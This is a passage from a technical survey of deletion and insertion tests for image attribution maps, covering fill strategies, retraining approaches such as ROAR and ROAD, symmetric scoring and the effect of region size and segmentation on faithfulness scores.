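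The second proof concerns a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. It concludes that plain gradients now give the best order, but it gets the sign wrong. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature *raises* the score by an average of $0.5w_i$. In the example above, "deleting" $x_2$ would raise the score from 9 to 10.5 on average. Starting with the largest weights therefore gives the worst deletion score, and would give the best one only if the noise were subtracted. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights with this fill, but also on the inputs with a fill of 0. The proof also doesn't quite match the experiments, which replace each removed pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it.

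#### Why insertion looks stable

*Back to the Baseline* offers a less favourable explanation for insertion's steady ranking, which would normally count as a strength. The paper measures how unusual each altered image is by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. By this measure, about 80 per cent of insertion's score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of deletion's score comes from images that are still fairly normal.

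The 80 per cent figure is partly a chosen cut-off, because the plots behind it mark the steps in which each curve accumulates 80 per cent of its area. The contrast between the two curves is the safer finding. In an insertion test, a method may score well mainly because the first pixels it restores make the image more like those the network was trained on. That would favour the same methods whatever the fill, so the ranking would be stable without being a good guide to faithfulness.

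An image made entirely of fill may still contain evidence for a class. ResNet50 classified some such images with high confidence. When a deletion curve ends on one of them, the fill has replaced evidence for "husky" with evidence for something else.

#### A fill made for the model

*Back to the Baseline* proposes that a good fill should remove as much information as possible and keep the image close to the training distribution. The standard fills could not do both. Those that lowered the network's logits most also made the images most unusual.

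The paper's own fill comes from an optimisation. It looks for an image that makes every value in the network's second-to-last layer zero, so that the final layer has nothing to work with except its built-in constants. To keep the image fairly natural, the search fixes the strength of each wave at its average for real photographs, $r$, and adjusts only the positions $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|^2$$

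Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The results look very different across networks, which supports the claim that no single colour is neutral for all of them.

This fill removed more information than the standard ones for a given degree of strangeness, but that doesn't establish that it leads to more accurate rankings. The optimisation makes the *whole* image neutral, whereas a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, and a piece need not be neutral next to what remains of the photograph. The search may also miss the best solution. Since each network gets its own fill, deletion scores become even harder to compare between networks.

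### Removing patches inside a transformer

Attention masking blocks a transformer's attention to the deleted patches, so they need no fill. Poolpol and colleagues compared it with three ordinary fills in their study of breast MRI scans.

They trained their model on 792 scans, each of one breast, and tested it on 116. The model sorts scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". The scans were standardised so that most intensities lay near 0, and the "black" and "white" fills were set at −10 and 10, beyond anything in the test scans. A third fill used the lowest intensity found in each scan. These are the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

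| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the best method beats random deletion by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random deletion by 0.176. A researcher who tried only the black fill could reasonably conclude that none of these explanations was very useful.

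The random row suggests why, since random deletion does far more damage with the black fill than with attention masking, although both remove the same amount of the scan. An intensity of −10 seems to disrupt the model wherever it appears, so deleting the pixels that a good map selects would do little additional damage.

Of the fixed-intensity fills that Poolpol and colleagues tested, only black made the methods perform about as well as random deletion, though they report this result for fixed-intensity fills in general. With the white fill, the two best methods are clearly ahead of random, and with the lowest-intensity fill the gap is nearly as large as with attention masking. In this study the fill mostly affected how far apart the methods were. The ranking also changed, but less than Poolpol and colleagues conclude. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every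 column of their table, and the differences between these two are well within the margin of error.

The 0.412 entry for GMAR with attention masking is uncertain, because a second table in the paper lists 0.445 and 0.447 for its two versions. The model classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, so the study is weak evidence of how explanations of a strong classifier would compare.

Attention masking is probably the cleanest way to delete part of an image, but it works only for models that process patches separately and can do without some of them, so it can't be used to compare a transformer with a convolutional network. The transformer may also need extra training to handle many missing patches. Larger gaps between explanation methods' scores are encouraging, but they don't prove that the ranking is right.

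### Retraining on the altered images

Another approach is to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of each image, say 30 per cent, with the mean colour.
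3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

A strong argument for retraining comes from a test with random pixels. ResNet50 classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged images evidently still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

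Another experiment used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the answer, and removed the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly even though the first 12 features removed were useless, so a completely wrong ranking looked reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useful features were being removed.

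Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three photograph datasets. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) are popular, but all three did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. They were no better than an edge-detection filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

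Retraining was much less informative when Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, because all the methods ended up with similar accuracy.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a newly trained network rather than the one the map explains. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, suppose the original classifier relied only on the dog on the left. A faithful map highlights that dog. Once it is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the dog on the right, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the pictures, which is related to what the original network used but not identical to it.

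Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy very likely means the removed pixels mattered to the original network too, which is reasonable. They also argue that testing several levels of removal should expose duplicated evidence, since accuracy will fall sharply once the last copy is gone. This helps only if the map ranks the second copy highly, and there is no reason to expect that from a map of a network that ignored the second dog.

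Cost is a more mundane obstacle. The full set of experiments involved 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining creates a further problem, because the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as extra cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how serious it is.

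The simplest example is a task in which the network must determine whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a grey hole whose position still reveals the answer. The retrained network therefore stays accurate, and the good map appears to have failed.

They express the general case in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of deleted pixels) and $x'$ the altered image. Then:

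$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side determines the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the fill is a flat colour, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

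To find out how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels were deleted but not their values. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

This may also account for some of Hooker and colleagues' results. Random masks carry no information about the class, but masks made from gradients may roughly trace the object. A method could then do "worse than random" under ROAR partly because the shape of its masks indicated the class.

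#### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that is hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with more weight on the four that share a side with it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6} \sum (\text{4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12} \sum (\text{4 diagonal neighbours})$$

A missing pixel's neighbours may also be missing, so the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their smoothness. This method is called noisy linear imputation.

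The new fill made the results much more consistent. These are rank correlations between different ways of ranking the same eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
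| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so the resulting procedure, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), omits it. ROAD evaluated one explanation method in 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. It also tests the original network, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

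The agreement in the table is good evidence that a constant fill had been distorting the earlier rankings. It is weaker evidence that the new rankings are correct, because two tests can agree and share a bias. One likely source of bias is the interpolation, which takes its colours from the edge of the hole, so a hole in the middle of a snowfield fills with white. For the classifier that used snow to recognise wolves, ROAD would put back much of the evidence it was supposed to remove.

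#### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They slightly blurred finished attribution maps without using the model or the photograph, so the blurring could not have added information about how the model works. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

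This alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. If a map is a noisy estimate of each pixel's importance, then averaging neighbouring values may well produce a better estimate, in the same way that averaging several readings of a thermometer does. But Song and colleagues also compared two kinds of deletion that ignore the model completely. On a dataset of bird photographs, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and retrained the network each time:

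| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Noise reduction can't explain this difference, because there was no estimate to improve. As with the husky's head, a compact hole hides more than scattered specks do. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that select solid blobs than to maps that select specks, whether or not the model relied on those blobs. Across the methods Song and colleagues tested, the smoothness of the masks accounted for between 82 and 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. They recommend reporting a measure of smoothness beside the score.

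### Training with one patch missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, train on altered images without leaking the class. They divide each photograph into 16 patches and continue training an existing network, with one randomly chosen patch deleted in half of the images. The position of the hole is unrelated to the class because the patch is chosen at random. The choice also doesn't depend on any attribution map, so the same network can be used to test every explanation method.

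The test deletes each of the 16 patches in turn and records how far the logit of the target class falls. It then adds up the map's values within each patch and computes the rank correlation, $r$, between the two lists. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the average over all $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\left(\text{attribution in each patch},\ \text{fall in logit without that patch}\right)$$

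A perfect ranking of the patches scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.

The choice of fill had very little effect on how Hesse and colleagues' test ranked explanation methods. They repeated the whole procedure, including the training, once with random noise and once with a blurred copy of the photograph in place of the constant fill. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Their test is about as insensitive to the fill as any of these tests.

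The best general-purpose explanation method for ResNet50 scored only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network designed so that its decisions are easy to trace to small areas of the image, scored 0.797, but it classifies images somewhat less accurately. The extra training moved a version of Integrated Gradients ahead of Grad-CAM and related methods, which had scored highest without it. The two rankings still correlated at 0.89, so the change was limited.

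Like ROAR, this test is open to the objection that it examines an altered network, but the alteration is much milder here because retraining starts from the network's existing weights. ResNet50's accuracy on intact photographs moved only from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. The probabilities it gave to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet50 and a different network, VGG-16. The retrained network closely resembles the original, but someone who wants to explain a model already in use in a hospital will be explaining a slightly different one.

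Deleting only one patch at a time is a more serious limitation. In the photograph of two dogs, removing any one patch hardly changes the score, so the test treats both dogs as nearly irrelevant and gives no credit to a map that highlights them. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the approximation simple. Extending the method to larger deletions would require training on images with many patches missing, which would make the network differ more from the one being explained.

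### Generated content

Image-generating models can fill in the removed pixels with content that looks like part of a real photograph. This method, called inpainting, directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar images.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared five fills by deleting random regions and measuring how well the network kept its original prediction. Fills generated by a diffusion model preserved the prediction best. Their effect on a vision transformer was also very close to that of removing the patches inside the transformer. The two techniques work in almost entirely different ways, so their agreement is a good argument for both.

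A fill can disrupt a network even when its pixels are realistic. One of the other fills used content from a different training photograph, and it severely reduced the network's confidence, apparently because parts of two different objects, such as a dog and a teapot, are contradictory evidence. People are also poor judges of which fills are disruptive. Flat patches of the mean colour disrupted a standard ResNet50 but had little effect on a ResNet50 trained with a more elaborate recipe.

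#### The inpainter may restore the evidence

*Back to the Baseline* uses the example of the husky in the snow to argue against inpainting. A faithful map highlights the snow, but when deletion removes part of it, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match what is left. The "wolf" score doesn't change, so the faithful map fails the test. If an unfaithful map highlights the dog, the generator replaces the dog with snow too, and the score may even rise. The experimenter can't tell from either result what the classifier relied on.

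The paper also gives an example in which the generator produced nearly the same picture from two very different masks, so both masks would get the same deletion score. It concludes that a fill should not depend on the image.

A defender of inpainting could reply that the test is answering a different question correctly. Given the rest of the photograph, a patch of snow is predictable, so it adds no information of its own. In statistical terms, the ideal inpainter averages the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the hole:

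$$f(x_{\text{kept}}) = \int f(x_{\text{kept}}, z)\, p(z \mid x_{\text{kept}})\, dz$$

This is a sensible definition of the information the kept pixels provide, but it probably doesn't capture what a user of the heatmap wants to know. Someone checking for a shortcut wants to know whether the classifier uses snow, even if the snow is predictable from the rest of the image. The result also depends on the generator's training data. If most huskies in that data appear in winter scenes, the generator may surround a lone husky with snow in a retention test, making the dog appear sufficient for "wolf".

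Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, found a related problem when they used inpainting to compute LIME explanations. LIME's superpixels often miss the outermost edge of an object. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left traces of them around its border, and the generator used those traces to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the mask by a few pixels made the generator fill the area with background instead.

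Lindl and colleagues were producing explanations, not scoring them, but the same problem could easily occur in a deletion test. A map that followed an object's outline slightly too tightly would score badly, while a looser map of the same object would score well. Their work also shows why people keep using generated fills despite this problem. For a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME identified the plaster as the most important region when they used inpainting, but not with any of the eight simple fills they tried.

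### Combining both directions

Blücher and colleagues also tried to make the choice of fill matter less. They built 40 versions of the deletion test from five fills, four region sizes and two networks, and used each to rank the same explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Among three well-known methods, changing the fill and the removal order could move Integrated Gradients from first place to last, so anyone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a version that favoured it.

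Their solution, Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), uses the same difference between areas as the Quality Gap Estimate. The reasoning starts from the area $R$ under the curve for a random order. A harsh fill makes $R$ small, so even a perfect map can't fall much further below it when the most important regions go first. A gentle fill makes $R$ large, and then there is little room above it when the least important regions go first. Adding the two gains cancels $R$ and leaves the least-important-first area minus the most-important-first area:

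$$\mathrm{SRG} = (A_{\text{least}} - R) + (R - A_{\text{most}}) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

With SRG, the 40 versions produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were mostly between adjacent ranks near the bottom. The scores also varied less across versions. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate directions. Blücher and colleagues concluded that SRG resolves the disagreement and makes computationally demanding fills such as diffusion unnecessary.

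*Back to the Baseline* disputes this. It computed SRG for 12 explanation methods with 10 fills and found the rankings as unstable as before. It attributes the disagreement to Blücher and colleagues having tested only fills that remove relatively little information. This may be part of the reason, but the later test also included more methods, and a longer list can be reordered in more ways. The two results are compatible if SRG stabilizes rankings with moderate fills but not with more extreme ones.

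The two-feature model from the start of the section shows that SRG isn't a complete solution. With a fill of 0, deleting $x_1$ first gives the scores 9, 3 and 0, and deleting $x_2$ first gives 9, 6 and 0. SRG is half the difference between the two middle values, so the map that ranks $x_1$ first scores 1.5 and the map that ranks $x_2$ first scores −1.5. With a fill of −2, the middle values are 1 and 0, and the same two maps score −0.5 and 0.5. The subtraction removes the overall damage that a fill does, but which map scores higher still depends on the fill, because changing a pixel to grey can affect the model's output differently from changing it to black.

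## How the size of the regions changes the score

A deletion test also depends on the size of the pieces in which the experimenter handles the image. Size enters at three points:

- The *explanation unit* is the smallest area to which the explanation method gives a value of its own. It is one pixel for a gradient map, one superpixel for LIME and one of 14 × 14 cells for Grad-CAM on VGG.
- The *ranking unit* is the area that the experimenter puts in order. Someone testing a gradient map may add up its values within square tiles and then rank the tiles.
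- The *deletion step* is the amount that disappears between one run of the model and the next.

The regions that an explanation scores, the regions that are ranked and the regions deleted at each step can all differ in size within one experiment. For example, an experimenter may stretch Grad-CAM's 196 cells over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, rank all 50,176 pixels separately and delete 1,000 at a time. Each cell covers 256 pixels, and the order of the pixels within a cell comes from the stretching rather than the network.

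A coarse explanation unit limits how closely the highlighted region can fit the evidence. If the model relies on a husky's eyes but the explanation can only select the whole head, the region may score well on both comprehensiveness and completeness while being larger than necessary. If the area is fixed, the unneeded pixels can take up space that other evidence would have filled, which lowers both scores. Grouping a fine map into coarse ranking units has a similar drawback, although averaging can also remove noise from the map.

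The size of the deletion step determines which ranking mistakes the curve can show. Suppose all the evidence for "husky" fills 1 per cent of the image, and removing it lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10. One map ranks this evidence first, and another ranks it behind 9 per cent of the image that the model ignores. With steps of 1 per cent, the areas under the deletion curves are 0.104 and 0.176. With steps of 10 per cent, both curves fall to 0.10 at the first step and both areas are 0.14. Large steps hide the same difference in insertion curves.

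This happens in practice with very large images, such as scanned microscope slides. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) notes that the evidence may cover less than 0.01 per cent of such an image, so deleting pixels in equal steps removes all of it at once. In a billion-pixel image, that is under 100,000 pixels, while a 1 per cent step removes 10 million. The paper therefore measures deletion on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the start of the curve.

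### Single pixels and speckle

Deleting one pixel removes very little information, because its neighbours usually have almost the same colour. Even deleting thousands of scattered pixels may remove less information than their total area suggests. But scattered deletions also cover the image in speckle, with sharp edges that photographs rarely contain, and an ordinary network may react to the speckle itself.

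Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that this reaction can reverse a comparison. They deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs and tracked VGG-16's scores. At first, deleting random pixels lowered the score faster than deleting the ones that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this result would make the random ranking the more faithful explanation. The effect faded as they deleted more pixels.

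The six explanation methods tested showed a similar pattern. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, whose top-ranked pixels are scattered, always scored better than Grad-CAM and two other methods, whose top-ranked pixels lie next to each other.

To separate the effect of speckle from the effect of removing content, Wang and Wang took the top 15,000 to 30,000 pixels in Grad-CAM's ranking and deleted them in random order. This lowered the score faster than deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order, and faster than random deletion across the whole image, so both the location of the deleted pixels and their scattering mattered. The gap between this method and Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the chosen pixels were deleted, which is what we would expect if speckle lowers the score. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels in a region is missing at random, the chance that exactly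 one of two neighbours is missing is $2p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p = 1/2$.

Wang and Wang acknowledge that the experiment can't isolate speckle completely, because scattering a fixed number of deletions also spreads them over a larger area. Still, a random order should not beat an informative order within the same region unless something other than the content matters.

Song and colleagues' retraining experiment seems to contradict this, since scattered deletions did much less damage than a solid rectangle. This is probably because a retrained network learns to ignore the specks, so only the lost information matters. A deletion test can favour scattered maps if the network isn't retrained, but it favours solid ones after retraining.

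Speckle should have the opposite effect on completeness. Keeping the top 10 per cent of a scattered map leaves isolated dots on a plain background, whereas keeping a solid region leaves a recognisable piece of the photograph. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, provide a useful test of this. They took gradient-based maps and averaged the values within superpixels, square tiles or random groups of pixels, keeping the number of groups the same. These are the areas under the curves, in per cent, for 200 ImageNet photographs:

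| Ranking unit | Gradients, deletion ↓ | Gradients, insertion ↑ | SmoothGrad, deletion ↓ | SmoothGrad, insertion ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14.0 | 54.2 | 11.1 | 60.3 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 11.1 | 63.7 |
| Square tiles | 21.4 | 58.0 | 20.9 | 60.9 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 20.4 | 44.8 |

Moving from single pixels to square tiles made the deletion score much worse but the insertion score slightly better. Averaging the map over random groups of pixels from across the image destroys most of its information about location. With SmoothGrad, these groups still scored slightly better than the tiles on deletion but 16 points worse on insertion, so the deletion score alone would not have distinguished a coarse map from a nearly meaningless one.

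Superpixels did well on both insertion and deletion here, but not for every method. With Integrated Gradients, they raised the insertion score from 60.5 to 64.4 but worsened the deletion score from 11.3 to 13.4.

### Large regions

Deleting a large region removes neighbouring pixels together, so none of them remains to make up for the loss of the others. But a larger region is more likely to combine evidence with irrelevant surroundings, as with the husky's head and the wall behind it, and the test can't measure their effects separately.

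Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, demonstrated the problem with the sliding-window method by placing a tennis ball on a blank 224 × 224 pixel image and covering parts of the image with squares 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and became larger than the ball. A 53-pixel square touches a 19-pixel ball at 71 different horizontal positions, so a drop in the score is a poor guide to where the ball is.

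The right size depends on the size of the evidence, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance. Even tiny changes in size can affect some scores. On real photographs, changing the square from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost identical, but a score for how well they located the object varied by about 10 per cent of its average. Deletion and insertion scores varied less.

A method can therefore do well at one scale and badly at another. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that one method may find the few pixels whose removal disrupts the network most but rank whole regions poorly, and another may do the reverse. The result at each scale is valid, but it doesn't show how good the method is in general.

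#### Size and fill

The size of a region can also change how well a fill removes its content. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, divided 100 ImageNet photographs into between 5 and 40 segments and covered random selections of segments with eight fills. Filling each segment with its own mean colour changed the network's output less than any of the other fills, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller.

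A small segment is often nearly uniform, so painting it in its mean colour hardly changes it. In one photograph, the network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83 per cent. When every segment but one was filled with its mean colour, the probability was still 77 per cent, while filling them with black lowered it to 9 per cent. A retention test that used mean colours would therefore make almost any segment look sufficient. The problem comes from using each segment's own colour. Fills that used one colour for all segments behaved much alike at every segment size.

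Generated fills have trouble with very small holes for a different reason. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill in deleted areas, normally in patches. When scattered pixels were filled instead, the masks were unlike those the generator was trained on, and the metric worked less well, especially for convolutional networks.

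### Ranking by the mean or the sum

When regions differ in size, the experimenter has to decide how to combine the pixel values in each one. A region of 100 pixels with a mean attribution of 0.5 has a sum of 50. A region of 400 pixels with a mean of 0.2 has a sum of 80. The smaller region therefore ranks first by mean but second by sum.

Which order is better depends on how the experimenter draws the curve. Suppose the map is exactly right, so that deleting the small region lowers a score of 130 by 50 and deleting the large one lowers it by 80. The horizontal axis can count either the regions removed or the pixels removed. These are the average heights of the two deletion curves, where lower is better:

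| Region deleted first | Axis counts regions | Axis counts pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Small region (ranked by mean) | 72.5 | 53 |
| Large region (ranked by sum) | 57.5 | 77 |

Ranking regions by the sum suits an axis that counts regions because it produces the largest fall per region, while ranking by the mean suits an axis that counts pixels because it produces the largest fall per pixel. The two rankings are identical if all the regions are the same size.

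#### IROF

Iterative Removal Of Features (IROF), which Rieger and Hansen (2020) proposed in *IROF*, deletes whole superpixels:

1. Divide the image into superpixels with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour.
2. Rank the superpixels by the mean absolute value of the attribution map within each one.
3. Replace them one by one with the mean colour of the dataset, starting with the highest-ranked.
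4. Divide the class score at each step by the original score, and compute the area *over* the resulting curve.

With $x^{(l)}$ for the image after $l$ of its $L$ superpixels have gone, the score is the average over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{IROF} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{AOC}\left( \frac{f_c(x_n^{(l)})}{f_c(x_n)} \right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

A higher IROF score is better. IROF ranks superpixels by the mean but counts them along the axis, which is the worse of the two combinations for mean ranking in the example above. The effect is probably small because SLIC's superpixels tend to be similar in size, but it would grow with an algorithm that mixed very large and very small segments. Taking absolute values also gives a high rank to a superpixel with strong evidence *against* the class, although deleting it should raise the class score.

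Rieger and Hansen tested whether IROF could tell a real explanation from a random one. For 40 images, they deleted the top 10 per cent according to a gradient map, deleted a random 10 per cent, and compared the damage with a paired t-test:

| Deletion test | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels, mean colour | 5.44 | 0.000004 |
| Square tiles, mean colour | 2.77 | 0.009 |
| Single pixels, mean colour | 2.10 | 0.043 |
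| Single pixels, black | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| Superpixels, black | 1.58 | 0.122 |

In this experiment, superpixels separated the map from chance much more clearly than tiles or single pixels did when the fill was the mean colour, but they did worse than single pixels when it was black. Neither of those two black-fill results reached the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper's text reports every *p*-value as below it.

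In their own experiments on a skin disease classifier, an edge detector that used no information about the network scored 30.3 on IROF, higher than LIME (23.2), plain gradients (25.7) and Integrated Gradients (29.2), but lower than Grad-CAM (35.2) and SmoothGrad (35.3). This is a reason for caution, since either the three lower-scoring explanations were poor or the test rewards maps that follow the outlines of a lesion.

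### How much the segmentation matters

A method can also compute its explanation over superpixels. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took apart the methods that hide segments of an image and record the output. They recombined the parts into over 300 pipelines, ran them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks, and scored the resulting maps with Symmetric Relevance Gain.

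The pipelines divided the image into either a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels. They then calculated the importance of each segment with formulas from several well-known methods. Some gave every pixel in a segment the same value, while others blended the values near the borders. These are the average scores, in per cent, for pipelines that smoothed the masks in the same way:

| Segments | Values | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
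|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | One per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Blended | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | One per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Blended | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one value per segment, switching from the grid to superpixels adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while formulas in the same row differ by at most 1.3. Papers that introduce a new formula and test it with their own segmentation may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of the segmentation. But with blended values, superpixels add only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about the same as the difference between formulas. The number of random samples mattered more than either the segmentation or the formula. RISE's average rose from 16.0 with 50 samples to 25.6 with several thousand.

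Both kinds of segmentation had about 49 segments, so the study tests the effect of segment shape, not size. When Bansal and colleagues varied the number of superpixels in LIME, the standard deviation of the insertion scores was 130.5 times as large as when they changed only the random seed. The ratio is this large partly because they averaged the scores over 1,735 images before measuring the variation, which cancels most of the random differences between seeds but not the effect of superpixel size. Still, it shows that repeating LIME with new seeds reveals almost nothing about how much its average score depends on the segmentation.

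#### Fidelity and stability

Larger units can make a map more stable. If the noise in each pixel's value is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $n$ pixels has a noise variance of $\sigma^2 / n$. But averaging also removes any real differences between the pixels in a unit.

Gong and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet. They measured stability by the visual similarity of maps from two separately trained networks, and fidelity by the correlation between the average attribution of randomly chosen regions and the fall in probability after deleting them. Small superpixels made the maps much more stable with little loss of fidelity, and sometimes improved both. Very large ones could harm both. Between 1,000 and 2,000 superpixels per image worked well, which is 25 to 50 pixels each in a common 224 × 224 image. That range comes from gradient maps, which are noisy at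 the level of single pixels, and there is no reason to expect it to suit other methods.

Region size made little difference in a study with smoother maps. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, measured how similarly two networks ranked the parts of an image, to test whether one was using a shortcut such as a person's gender. On photographs of faces, the correlation for ResNet50 was 0.96 or 0.97 with two sizes of grid and with 64 or 256 superpixels. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which produces only 49 cells for ResNet50, so every division was finer than the map. The study also involved no deletion, so it doesn't show that deletion scores would be equally steady.

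Superpixels may help with completeness too. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) selects regions that should reproduce the model's prediction at a chosen rate, here 95 per cent. For pictures of playing cards explained with KernelSHAP, the rate achieved was 98.9 per cent with superpixels and 92.8 per cent with single pixels. But with another method, FastSHAP, single pixels did slightly better on two datasets. The comparison also fixes the target rate but not the area of the regions, so a better rate may partly reflect larger regions.

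### Changing only the deleted tiles

The effect of tile size is easiest to isolate when the heatmaps stay fixed and only the tiles change. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) scored the same heatmaps with tiles of 8 × 8 and 14 × 14 pixels, ranking the tiles by their summed attribution. Their explanation method, which adds noise inside the network to estimate how much information each area provides, beat ten other methods in five of six settings, across three metrics and two networks.

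Testing two tile sizes is better than testing one, but 8 × 8 and 14 × 14 are close, since the larger tile has only three times the area of the smaller. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses tiles of 39 × 39 pixels, which have 24 times the area of the 8 × 8 tiles. A ranking of methods that holds for small tiles may not hold for tiles this large.

Such large tiles also make the start of the curve less informative. *Playing the network backward* reports the area under the first 5 per cent of the curve as well as the first 20 per cent. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, 5 per cent is about 2,500 pixels, or fewer than two tiles, so the 5 per cent measure depends almost entirely on which one or two tiles the map ranks highest.

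Blücher and colleagues used four region sizes in their 40 versions of the deletion test, but they also changed the fill and the network, so the many rankings they found can't be attributed to size alone.

### Objects, text boxes and organs

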